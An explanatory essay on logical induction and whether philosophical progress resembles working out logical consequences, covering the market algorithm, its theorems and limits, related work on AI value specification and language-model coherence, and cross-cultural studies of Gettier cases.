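A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom in this sense if, whenever an efficient rule picks out infinitely many of them, a proportion p of those it picks are true in the long run. The definition has to cover rules that look at the market's prices, because the pi trader uses such a rule to decide on which days to sell. If the sentences with even n were true more often than the rest, some trader could profit from the difference, and the prices would have to reflect it. Once a computer has calculated a particular digit, the price of the sentence about that digit moves to 0 or 1.

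Logical induction uses the record of how similar sentences turned out as the guidance that Hacking's standard lacked. This requires many such sentences and a way to eventually settle them.

### Why orders must change smoothly with prices

Prices depend on what traders want to buy, which itself depends on prices, so a market can have no stable price. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents", which the language of arithmetic can express using a technique of Gödel's. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and its shares are worth a dollar, so a trader should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and the trader should sell. A trader that follows this rule, one share at a time, will trade at every price the market sets.

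Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring that a trader's order vary continuously with the price, without jumps. For example, a trader might order 10 × (0.50 − price) shares. It then buys one share at 40 cents, sells one at 60 cents, and does nothing at 50 cents. Any continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. In effect, traders can see prices only to a finite precision.

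"Logical Induction" proves that when a sentence says its own probability is below some threshold, the probability a logical inductor gives it approaches that threshold. The paper's example is a friend who owns a very precise brain scanner and asks how likely you think it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that the claim is true, your confidence should drop, and if you become confident that it is false, your confidence should rise. You end up so close to 80% that you cannot tell whether the scanner will find you above or below it. A reasoner can therefore have stable opinions about her own opinions, which she would need for any philosophical question about her own judgement.

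### Building the market

The central result of *Logical Induction* is an algorithm that satisfies this definition of rationality for any deductive process. This matters because some definitions of rationality are impossible to satisfy. The algorithm uses three procedures.

Logical induction begins with a list of all efficient traders. A computer can generate the list by pairing every possible program with every possible time limit of the right kind, and replacing the program's trading order with "do nothing" whenever it runs over its limit. One program on the list has the figure 0.10 built in and trades on the digits of pi accordingly, and nobody has to know in advance which program it is.

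A procedure called Budgeter then gives each trader a budget of b dollars. It scales down any order that could take the trader's losses past b in some plausible world, and it stops a trader that has already used up its budget. The algorithm runs every trader with every whole-number budget. If a trader's losses are limited, some budget will be large enough never to restrict its trades.

TradingFirm adds all these budgeted traders together. The kth trader on the list with budget b gets the weight 2^−(k+b), so traders further down the list count for less, and on day n the firm uses only the first n traders. Because the version with budget b can lose at most b dollars, the whole firm can lose at most

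Σₖ Σ_b 2^−(k+b) × b = 2 dollars.

If the pi trader is tenth on the list and needs a budget of 3 dollars, its weight is 2^−13, or 1 in 8,192, so the firm gains one dollar for every 8,192 dollars the trader makes. A fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited, so if any efficient trader can exploit the market, the firm can too.

MarketMaker finds prices that the firm cannot exploit. It takes the firm's strategy for the day and looks for prices at which the firm would barely trade. To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues consider a rule for adjusting them: add to each price the number of shares the firm would order at that price, and cut off the result at 0 and 1. Because this rule is continuous, a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm orders nothing, except perhaps shares it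 buys for a dollar or sells for nothing, on which it cannot make a profit. For example, if the firm orders 5 × (0.10 − price) shares, the rule leaves a price of 0.10 unchanged. Applying the rule repeatedly may not reach that price, since a starting price of 0.30 drops to 0, rises to 0.50, and then alternates between 0 and 0.50.

The exact prices may not be fractions that a computer can write down, so MarketMaker tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the firm's order for day n can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. The firm's total gain therefore stays below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar, so the firm does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

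### What follows from the criterion

The authors derive a long list of theorems from the criterion, most of them by describing a trader that would grow rich if the theorem were false. Convergence is the simplest. For every sentence φ, the price settles down to a limit,

P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ).

If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 and sell it at 60, earning 20 cents each time.

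These limits are also coherent, which means that they obey the ordinary laws of probability. Every theorem ends at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0, and if φ and ψ provably cannot both be true, then

P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

It follows that P∞(φ) ≤ P∞(ψ) whenever φ implies ψ. This is the rule that made it impossible to be uncertain about a digit of pi. A logical inductor satisfies it fully only in the limit, so the reasoner approaches logical omniscience but never has it on any particular day.

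Getting the theorems right in the limit is no great achievement, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out. A program could price everything at 0 and change a price to 1 whenever a proof appeared. What distinguishes a logical inductor is that its prices run ahead of the proofs. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that are all theorems, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows,

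no matter how long the proofs are. Imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms cannot prove this in general and each run takes far longer than the one before. The price of "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" will approach a dollar by day n, long before anyone could finish the run. The prices of the three separate outcomes will add up to nearly a dollar as well, even if nobody can tell which of them is right.

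"Logical Induction" compares this to the case of the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced formulas without rigorous proofs, and after Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust later ones that he could not yet prove. Philosophers also become confident of conclusions before they have good arguments for them, and this theorem models how that could be reasonable. The model applies to them only to the extent that they have been able to check earlier hunches of the same kind, as Hardy did.

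Another theorem concerns calibration: about 80% of the sentences priced near 80 cents turn out to be true, provided that proportion settles down. It may not settle if many sentences depend on a single fact. Suppose one digit of pi decides the next thousand sentences, another decides the ten thousand after those, and so on. Fifty cents is a reasonable price for each sentence, yet after each block the reasoner will look badly calibrated. Similarly, if most of a philosopher's opinions depended on one disputed premise, how often she turned out to be right would tell us little about how well she reasons.

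For questions that the axioms leave open, the relevant theorem is non-dogmatism:

if the axioms do not prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1, and if they do not refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0.

Suppose the price of a sentence φ that the axioms neither prove nor disprove fell towards 0. A trader with one dollar could buy a share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar but would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth a dollar in the plausible worlds where φ is true. The price must therefore stop somewhere above 0. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is one such sentence. If the axioms are consistent, a logical inductor based on them becomes confident that no contradiction will turn up within any length of proof that a computer could specify, but it never becomes certain that none exists.

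Logical induction therefore does not presuppose the strong form of the computation view. If a thinker's starting points leave a question open, unlimited reflection takes her to a settled probability strictly between 0 and 1. The theorems bound that probability but do not fix it. She can still ask what would follow if she accepted a further principle ψ, because the conditional prices Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ) form a logical inductor for the axioms plus ψ.

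Self-trust concerns the reasoner's attitude to her own future opinions. If Eₙ stands for what she expects on day n, and m is a later day chosen by a suitable rule, then for large n

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)].

In other words, she does not expect her opinion to move in any particular direction. A related theorem states, very roughly, that

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.

If she learned that she would later think φ more than 95% likely, she would give it at least about 95% now. The exact version of the theorem makes an exception for sentences like χ, where she can foresee that her later self will be wrong. Gloor's thinker had to decide whether to trust a version of herself with enhanced intelligence. The theorem doesn't help her much, because a logical inductor's later prices come from the same algorithm and axioms as its earlier ones, whereas she worried that the enhancement might change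 how she reasons.

### What the authors concede

Nearly all these theorems describe what happens in the long run, which can be very long. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor if we set every price to 0 on day 23, or on any finite number of days. A human life is finite, so nothing a person believed during her life could violate the criterion, however foolish it was. The criterion describes an ideal towards which reasoning might tend, and we cannot use it to grade the reasoning anyone has actually done.

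There is also no general way to calculate when the prices become reliable. Suppose a computer could calculate, for any sentence and any margin of error, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of a dollar if the sentence were a theorem. The computer could then determine whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the price against smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence was a theorem, the search would find a proof. If it was not, non-dogmatism would keep its price some distance below a dollar, so the price would eventually fall outside one of the margins after the calculated day. Logicians have proved that no program can determine whether every sentence is a theorem in theories as strong as Peano arithmetic, so no program can calculate these days for every sentence and margin.

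The algorithm is also very slow, because it finds prices by trying one list after another. The authors call its running time "abysmal" and do not intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method for predicting observations. No computer can carry out that method, but useful methods in statistics share its basic idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones.

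A more important gap for philosophy is that the algorithm cannot decide what to think about. Someone who cares about Goldbach's conjecture cannot direct the algorithm to focus on sentences relevant to the conjecture. In Aaronson's examples, much of the skill lay in noticing that an easy method applied to a question that looked hard. A logical inductor replaces that skill with an exhaustive search through all efficient traders.

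Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty about new theories. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's equations, and when Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy, they counted this old observation in its favour. The hard part was inventing the theory. A logical inductor, they write, can "invent" theories only "by sheer brute force", by going through every efficient method of detecting patterns. This leaves open whether such a search could amount to forming a new concept. In their shorter 2017 paper, they add that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". Someone who watched a price rise from 0.4 to 0.6 might find nothing in the calculation that resembled a reason.

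*Logical Induction* also leaves open what a reasoner should conclude from assumptions that turn out to be impossible. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After the proof in 1994, strict logic allowed anything to follow from that assumption. This matters to philosophers too, because they often reason from positions they suspect are incoherent. *Logical Induction* suggests that a logical inductor's answers would probably be reasonable while the proof was still far off, but does not prove this.

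### Extensions and related work

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies two further things that a working theory of bounded reasoners would need and that logical induction doesn't provide: an upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do, and a usable estimate of how much computation she needs for a given task. An account of philosophical progress as limited computation would need both, for instance to explain why one problem took a decade and another two thousand years.

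*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) extends the subject from belief to choice. It sets out a standard of rationality for agents with limited computation and uses that standard to justify Nash equilibrium play, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others' strategies. Its conclusion leaves open whether the theory could help anyone build better real systems.

The original framework is also still in use. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as one answer to how a program should predict another program's behaviour when it hasn't been able to prove what the other will do. A program that relies on proof alone either proves within its time limit that the other will cooperate or fails to, and it has no way to express partial confidence. With logical induction, the program can assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and revise it while it searches for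 a proof.

Other recent work keeps the idea of measuring incoherence by a bettor's profit and gives up the infinite sequence of days. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) starts from a finite set of sentences in ordinary language whose logical relations are already known, and a language model that assigns a probability q(φ) to each. A bettor may trade at most one share in total. If x(φ) is the number of shares it buys, with negative numbers for sales, its guaranteed profit is

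g(x) = the smallest value, over all consistent worlds w, of Σ x(φ) × (w(φ) − q(φ)),

where w(φ) is 1 if φ is true in w and 0 if not. The model's incoherence is the largest guaranteed profit that any such bettor could make. For instance, if a model gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and its denial 0.5, a bettor who sells half a share of each takes in 55 cents, pays out exactly 50, and is sure of 5 cents. The paper also defines versions in which only restricted classes of bettors may trade, much as logical induction admits only efficient traders. It requires in addition that a model give the same probability to a claim however the question is phrased, including in another language.

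Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied a measure of this kind to forecasts. They asked language models for the probabilities of events built from data on stock returns, then calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers. They found substantial incoherence, which was greater when the events had richer logical relations to one another. Irrelevant details in the question could increase it about tenfold. The method doesn't require knowing how the events turned out, which would be an advantage in philosophy, where nobody can look up the answers. It can also score a single day's opinions, which logical induction cannot do. But the investigator has to know the logical relations between the claims to calculate the profit, and in philosophy those relations are often in dispute.

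## What would take the place of proof in a philosophical question?

A logical inductor learns from proofs. When a statement is proved, traders who bought it profit and can place larger bets, which gives them more influence on later prices. There are no such proofs about fairness or knowledge, so anyone applying the theory to philosophy needs another way to determine which traders profit.

The requirement is fairly loose. The algorithm needs a source of messages that keeps adding new ones and never takes one back. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm has no access to what statements mean. If someone numbers the basic sentences of arithmetic and connects the algorithm to a theorem prover, the algorithm receives only messages such as "92305 or 19666 is true" and "8517 is false", and its prices become accurate on that basis alone. The numbers could also stand for the bits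 of a webcam picture.

A philosopher could try to supply such messages by writing down axioms, recording her verdicts on cases, or defining a process of reflection so precisely that its output is a mathematical fact.

### Axioms

If a reasoner writes down principles such as "knowledge requires truth" and lets a theorem prover derive their consequences, every theorem about logical inductors applies unchanged. But philosophers argue about the principles at least as much as about what follows from them. Suppose one axiom were Meno's definition of virtue as the power to procure good things. Since gold is a good thing, the prover would soon list "a successful thief has virtue" and never remove it. Meno backed away from his definition when Socrates showed him a consequence of this kind, but a reasoner who treats the definition as an axiom cannot.

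She could instead treat the principle as a hypothesis and assign it a probability. This works even for a theory with infinitely many axioms. If each axiom had an independent chance of one half, the first ten would all be true with a probability of 1 in 1,024, and the whole theory would have a probability of zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor avoids this. As long as a computer can list the axioms and they are consistent with what is already accepted, the limiting probability that the first n are all true stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is. Rival philosophical theories could therefore all keep a positive probability. But hypotheses have to be tested against something, and in Meno's case that was the verdict that getting gold unjustly is not virtue.

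### Verdicts on cases

Suppose the list consists of a person's verdicts. On Monday she judges a case c unfair, and "c is unfair" goes on the list. On Thursday, after talking it over, she judges c fair, and "c is not unfair" goes on the list too. No world now agrees with the whole list. The definition of exploitation values a trader's holdings only in worlds that agree with the list, so after Thursday no trader's profits can grow. No trader therefore exploits any market, and every market passes the test, whatever its prices.

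A reflecting person can avoid the contradiction by recording the stage of each verdict. Let R(s, c) be her verdict on case c at stage s. "R(1, c) = unfair" remains true even if she changes her mind later, so it can stay on the list. Traders in the market can then bet on her later verdicts.

Imagine that she judges a long series of cases and reconsiders each one a week later. Some of her first verdicts are of a recognizable kind, for instance quick judgements that a stranger's misfortune was his own fault, and she reverses 7 of every 10 of these. Let ρₙ be the statement that she will reverse the nth verdict of this kind, that is, R(2, cₙ) ≠ R(1, cₙ). If the price of ρₙ were always 50 cents, a trader who bought one share at a time would gain on average

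0.70 × 1 − 0.50 = 0.20 dollars a share.

At 90 cents, a seller would gain the same amount. If no efficient rule predicts the reversals any better than this overall rate does, the theorem that fixed the price of distant digits of pi gives

Pₙ(ρₙ) → 0.70.

So just after she blames the stranger, the price of "she will still blame him next week" is about 30 cents. If she reasoned like a logical inductor, she would not have been confident in blaming him, because she would already have adjusted her opinion for any change she could predict.

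The rate of reversal doesn't have to be steady. Another theorem covers cases in which an efficient program can find out how each prediction turned out before the next price is due. Count ρₙ as 1 if she reverses the verdict and 0 if she doesn't. Then the average error over the first N cases,

(1/N) × Σ (Pₙ(ρₙ) − ρₙ),

approaches zero as N grows, even if the frequency of reversals keeps swinging. Where feedback comes late and the frequency is unstable, Garrabrant and colleagues warn that the prices "might be pure guesswork". Late feedback is common in philosophy. Someone who changes her mind about free will after thirty years does not get many chances to learn from the experience.

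Prices can also reflect which verdicts she is more likely to reverse. Suppose she gives half of her verdicts when tired and reverses 9 in 10 of those, but reverses only 5 in 10 of the ones she gives when rested. The overall rate is still 7 in 10. If all shares were priced at 70 cents, a trader could buy shares in the reversal of verdicts she gave when tired and sell shares in the reversal of the others, gaining 20 cents per share on average, so the prices would have to move to about 90 and 50 cents.

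This shows that tiredness predicts reversal, but not why. Perhaps she overlooks things when she is tired, and reflection corrects her. Or perhaps she is franker when she is tired, and by the following week she has talked herself into the view her friends expect of her. Both explanations fit the same record and lead to the same prices, but she should trust her later verdict if the first is true and her earlier verdict if the second is. Like Yudkowsky's bad calculator, which answers a question about its own display, a market in her verdicts forecasts what she will say, when she wanted to know whether the stranger was to blame.

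The theorems also assume a list that a computer could generate, and a living person's verdicts may not form such a list. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that the framework could handle observations as well as theorems, but they leave developing this idea to later work.

### Reflection written out as a program

The remaining proposal tries to deal with both difficulties. It is to describe conditions of reflection that are good enough for the later verdicts to deserve trust, precisely enough that the verdicts follow by calculation. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012) outlines the best-known example. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing a process that would work it out.

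The definition starts with an emulation of a human being, a computer model of a brain detailed enough to respond as that person would. It places the emulation in a hypothetical environment with access to powerful resources and adopts whatever values the emulated person eventually decides on. The result is code that would output a utility, a number measuring how good things are, if someone ran it for an extremely long time. The code fixes this number even if nobody runs it, just as the definition of pi fixes its digits.

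Gloor's retreat by the lake is a similar idea described in words. Once the idea is written as code, R(s, c) is the output of a program, which the language of arithmetic can describe. Doubt about what the person would conclude is then logical uncertainty in the strict sense. A theorem prover can list "R(3, c) = yes" after running the program that far. Of the three proposals, this comes closest to making philosophy a branch of mathematics.

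Christiano thought the definition was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not consider it an adequate goal. It appealed partly because it left difficult philosophical work to someone with more time. For the computation view, this is also its main limitation, because the definition specifies who will do the philosophy and under what conditions, but not how she will do it. If she needs a new concept, she has to form it inside the emulation however people ordinarily do.

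He later worried that the hypothetical people's circumstances would be so unlike ours that they might reach conclusions we would reject, and that an AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract calculation. In a revised version, ordinary people each say what they want for the future of the world they live in, and can pass the question on to people living slightly later. But someone far along the chain may realise that things went wrong before her time, and if she reports it, the AI will choose a different future, in which she never exists.

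There is a more general objection to using any such process as a definition. The process could go wrong if, for example, the emulated person went mad from isolation or invented an argument so seductive that she couldn't see past it. If "right" meant whatever the process produces, these could not be failures. We can add precautions against the failures we think of, but to recognise them we have to use the judgement that the process was supposed to replace. The output of a well-designed process might still be excellent evidence about what a person values. That is a weaker role than proof has in arithmetic, where a correct proof settles whether a theorem follows from the axioms.

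June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI looks for a person's values in the structure of her brain. According to *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, the method first works out what her mental states are about. It starts with sense data, which refer to their own occurrence, and combines them logically and causally to build other contents. The result is a decision algorithm that describes how she chooses what to do. The algorithm also identifies the "ethical factors" she is trying to get right when she decides what to value, or how to decide. Working out the implications of those factors shows what she should do.

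In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku argues that writing such theories in mathematical logic prevents vagueness and ambiguity. The factors would serve as axioms that an investigator discovers in the brain, so Ku's method is close to a literal version of the computation view. It also assumes more than Christiano's definition, because it has a theory of values built in, whereas Christiano's emulated person can make up her own mind about what values are. If people's moral opinions depend heavily on their surroundings and on what earns them status, their most basic norms may settle very little. A later proposal, which Leake and Persson set out mathematically in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, also relies on an idealized process, in this case one of questions and answers.

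### When is a verdict final?

An exact process still leaves open which of its verdicts to count, because a reflecting person can go on changing her mind. The obvious choice is the verdict she eventually settles on. Let E(c) be the statement that her verdict on c is eventually yes for good:

there is a stage t such that, at every later stage s, R(s, c) = yes.

No finite record of verdicts can verify or refute this statement. A single yes would verify the claim that she says yes at some stage, and a single no would refute the claim that she says yes at every stage. But a thousand yeses in a row would not verify E(c), because she may say no at stage 1,001. That no would not refute E(c) either, because she may return to yes and stay there.

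A proof can sometimes establish E(c) when observation cannot. If R is a program and someone proves that it only repeats itself after stage 50, then a finite amount of checking settles E(c). But no general method can find such proofs for every program, and a program that emulates a philosopher with a good library is unlikely to be one of the simple cases.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Wei Dai compares philosophy to a machine described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, prints its answer and stops. Schmidhuber's "General Turing Machine" may edit what it has already printed. It counts as solving a problem if, after a finite number of edits, its output is correct and never changes again, even if the machine never stops. Someone watching it can't tell whether the current output is final. Dai thinks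 this is a lot like philosophy, in which people keep revising their opinions in response to an endless stream of new ideas and counterarguments. A proof can end a mathematical debate, but there may be no fixed number of rounds after which every philosophical debate is over.

A logical inductor is a machine of this kind. Its prices keep changing, each one approaches a limit, and no program can calculate in general when a price has come close. It can even follow a verdict that settles without notice. Suppose that R is a program and that the verdict on c is yes from stage 50 onwards. The statements "R(50, c) = yes", "R(51, c) = yes" and so on are then all provable by running the program, and they are easy to write down. The theorem about sequences of provable statements therefore applies, and

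Pₙ(R(n, c) = yes) → 1.

But there may never be a day when anyone can announce that the verdict has settled. If the axioms do not prove E(c), the price of E(c) itself converges to something below a dollar.

Logical induction matches Dai's picture of philosophy in that its output is always open to revision, but its input never is. Dating the verdicts only partly fixes this. Dai's essay divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden state that changes how one does both. Logical induction has counterparts for most of this. The list of traders supplies the proposals, the growing list of proofs determines which traders make money, and gains and losses change how much each trader can bet. But no trader can change what counts as a proof, whereas a philosopher who is persuaded that intuitions about bizarre cases are worthless will evaluate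 every later argument differently and discard the verdicts she has already given about such cases.

One reader of Dai's essay suggested that instead of relying on a fixed standard, researchers could build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and begin to trust them once the models consistently agreed with one another and with careful human reasoners. Dai replied that the models might all fail on some class of problems that nobody had tested because nobody knew it existed. This risk is smaller in mathematics because a proof checker applies the same rules to new kinds of theorems as to old ones.

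### Statements that are never settled

Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement φ, and no verdict ever decides it. Its price still converges. Taken together, the limiting prices form a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of completing the theory, each of which answers every question the axioms leave open. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that simple statements can't end up too close to 0 or 1. If k is, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, then

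C × 2⁻ᵏ ≤ P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2⁻ᵏ,

where C is a positive constant that does not depend on φ. This is a weak restriction. For k = 20, the lower bound is about a millionth of C, so the limit could be almost anything.

Two logical inductors with the same axioms can converge to different values. Suppose the axioms don't mention some basic statement b, and one inductor's price for b settles at 70 cents, so its price for "not b" settles at 30. Because the axioms don't mention b, swapping b and "not b" everywhere in the inductor's price lists gives an equally good logical inductor for the same axioms, but its price for b settles at 30 cents. Neither inductor is mistaken, and no later discovery will give a reason to prefer one over the other.

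If philosophers reasoned this way, two of them could accept the same principles, give the same verdicts and think forever, and still disagree about what those principles and verdicts leave open. Yudkowsky treated agreement between people as a sign that they are asking the same question, but lasting disagreement would not show that they are asking different ones.

For statements like E(c), convergence does not even guarantee that the price ends up on the right side of 50 cents. Suppose a contrary person watches the market's price for the statement that she will eventually settle on yes. At each stage she says yes if the price is 50 cents or less, and no if it is higher. The price must converge. If its limit is below 50 cents, she settles on yes and the statement is true, and if its limit is above 50 cents, she settles on no and the statement is false. The price therefore ends up on the wrong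 side unless its limit is exactly 50 cents. Few people form their opinions this way, but the example shows that there is no general guarantee that an inductor's price for "this is what she would finally conclude" will approach the truth.

### Betting without waiting for a proof

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, designed a market for statements of this form. They object that logical induction is "theory-dependent", because somebody has to choose a formal theory before the market opens, and the framework gives no reason to believe that theory. They want the reason to be that traders who rely on the theory make a lot of money. They also object that logical induction neglects the relation between a general claim and its instances. With the verdicts on c, for example, the price of each later yes can approach a dollar while the price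 of "yes for good" does not.

Their market replaces proof with a game between a Verifier and a Falsifier, adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. The Verifier chooses a finite set of examples wherever a statement contains "there is", and the Falsifier does so wherever it contains "for every". The game ends with a plain claim that someone can check. In the game for E(c), the Verifier names a stage, say 50, and the Falsifier names a later one, say 9,000. The Verifier wins a dollar if R(9,000, c) is yes. The price of a share is what traders will pay to play the Verifier's side, so a claim about an endless future becomes a bet on particular verdicts.

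Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call a statement true in a constructive sense if some computable strategy for the Verifier beats every computable strategy for the Falsifier, and false if the reverse holds. They argue that a statement's price approaches a dollar if it is true in this sense and zero if it is false. The price of any other statement also converges, but they leave open what value it converges to.

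This result seems too good when applied to E(c). If the verdict stays yes from stage 50 on, the Verifier wins every game by naming 50. If the verdict never settles on yes, the Falsifier can win by running the program until a no turns up. One side therefore always has a winning strategy, and the price should approach the right answer in every case. But the contrary person could watch this market's price instead, and then no price that converged could be right about her. The problem appears to be that the rules let a player pass while working out a move. When the verdict has settled on yes, a Falsifier who keeps searching for a no never finds one, never moves and never has to pay. A deadline would prevent this, but it would also defeat a Falsifier who needed more time to find a genuine no. The difficulty of knowing when reflection is over therefore remains, as the difficulty of deciding when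 a bet is due.

Their paper ends by discussing statements that no future observation will directly settle, such as "Bob committed the crime". They suggest that people find this statement meaningful because it is correlated with others that can be checked, for instance that someone will find evidence against Bob, or that an employer who hires him will find office supplies missing. They call it a "useful fiction" that captures what the checkable statements have in common. "Unfair" might work the same way, connecting many verdicts made on particular dates without being identical to any of them. The market would then also have to decide which such terms to introduce, and they think a system that could do this would do essentially what an intelligent agent does. They present this as an ambitious problem for future research.

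### Learning when no feedback is certain

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, questions the assumption that a learner needs a class of statements that are beyond doubt. He distinguishes a descriptive sense of a person's values from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, the facts are what she would actually do, or which arguments would actually move her. In the normative sense, he thinks there are no such foundational facts. She has a way of revising her opinions, and she also has opinions about what makes a way of revising them legitimate, but those opinions are open to revision too.

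If the judge's tired and rested verdicts differ in 40 cases out of 100, she can't tell from that figure alone which to trust. She needs a further judgement, perhaps that tiredness makes people careless, and she might be wrong about that too. Under Demski's proposal, a system that learns values would accept feedback at all these levels. People could give it several imperfect measures of what they care about, point out the flaws in each, and comment on how it reasons about those flaws. It would treat none of this feedback as certain, so it would weigh a reversed verdict as evidence alongside the earlier verdict and opinions about which to trust more.

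Demski counts logical induction as progress in this direction, since a logical inductor learns how to assign probabilities and is not confined to one fixed rule for updating them. Its list of proofs is still beyond question, however, and he wants a framework in which nothing has that status. An obvious objection is that any formal theory needs some fixed rules, which it could never revise. In response, Demski compares the framework to a programmable computer, whose rigid hardware puts very few limits on the programs it can run. The comparison clarifies the aim, but such a theory would need its own theorems, because the guarantees of logical induction all depend on a list of proofs from which nothing is ever withdrawn.

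## Which philosophical discoveries look like the working out of consequences?

The computation view's strongest cases are philosophical arguments explicit enough that a computer could check every step, even though nobody can prove the premises. Two of the best known are the refutation of an old definition of knowledge and the discovery that several plausible beliefs about the value of future people can't all be true.

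### Smith's ten coins

Many philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. On this definition, a person knows something if and only if she believes it, it is true, and she has good reason to believe it. Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) gave two counterexamples in about three pages.

In one of them, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted the coins in Jones's pocket and found ten. Smith therefore believes that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job and, without knowing it, he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good reason to. But he doesn't seem to know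 it, because it is true by virtue of the coins in his own pocket, which he hasn't counted.

The argument against the definition is short:

1. If knowledge is justified true belief, Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins.
2. Smith does not know this.
3. Therefore knowledge is not justified true belief.

The first premise depends on two assumptions that Gettier states before telling the story: a person can be justified in believing something false, and if she is justified in believing P and deduces Q from it, she is justified in believing Q. The second premise is a verdict that Gettier does not prove.

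On the computation view, the verdict was already implicit in the way people used the word "know", and Gettier found a case that revealed it. Most philosophers who read the paper agreed with him at once, without learning any new facts. The Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara had described a similar case in the eighth century, in which someone sees a cloud of insects above a fire, mistakes it for smoke, and correctly concludes that there is a fire. But philosophers are a small and highly trained group, and their teachers may have passed on the verdict along with the definition. Finding out whether it was implicit in ordinary use requires asking people who have never studied the question.

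### Asking people who are not philosophers

In a 2001 study, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave students at Rutgers University a story about Bob, who believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has owned a Buick for years. Bob doesn't know that the Buick has been stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill's car is American or only believes it. Of 66 Western students, 49 (74%) answered that he only believes it, compared with 10 of 23 East Asian students (43%) and 9 of 23 students of South Asian background (39%). If these figures were reliable, Gettier would have worked out a consequence of one culture's concept of knowledge.

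Later research has mostly not supported them. Kim and Yuan used the same story in a 2015 study and found no evidence of a cross-cultural difference, according to FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in a register of replications. Stich himself joined a larger project, *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015), which surveyed 521 people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States in their own languages. The researchers analysed the answers of 245, leaving out anyone who thought a character's belief was unjustified, because a story tests the definition only for people who find the belief justified.

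In one of their stories, Paul Jones's wife Mary is hours late coming home. He telephones a hospital, hears that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, and rushes out. The patient is a different Mary Jones, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital. The researchers asked a plain question, whether Paul knew that his wife was in hospital, and a contrastive one, whether he knew it or felt he knew it but didn't actually know. On the contrastive question, between 65% and 95% of people in each country chose the second answer for each of the two Gettier stories. On the plain question, about two thirds of the Bengali speakers in the Indian sample said that the characters did know. Machery and colleagues suspect that the Bengali verb *jáná* covers some of what English speakers mean by "believe".

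*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2017) reports answers to the hospital story from 24 sites and in 17 languages. The analysis covers 2,230 of 2,838 responses. On the contrastive question, a majority denied knowledge at 23 of the sites, typically between 70% and 90%. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel, too small for a firm conclusion. On the plain question, a clear majority denied knowledge at only about a third of the sites. At five sites, including those in France and Italy, most people said that Paul knew.

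The same people therefore gave different verdicts on the same story when the wording changed. One explanation is that "know" sometimes means only "feel certain", as when a fan says she just knew her team would win, and the contrastive question rules out that meaning. Another is that the question prompts people to give a particular answer, an objection Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman had raised against an earlier study with a similar question. The first explanation favours the computation view, while the second implies that the question partly creates the verdict it is supposed to reveal.

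The 2017 study also included a short test of whether people stop to check an answer that comes to mind quickly. The odds of denying that Paul knew were two to three times as high for people with the top score as for those with the lowest. The computation view predicts this if the verdict takes some working out. But personality also mattered. The researchers estimate that if 80% of the least conscientious people denied knowledge, only about 60% of the most conscientious would. It is hard to see why conscientiousness should affect what follows from a concept, and Machery and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

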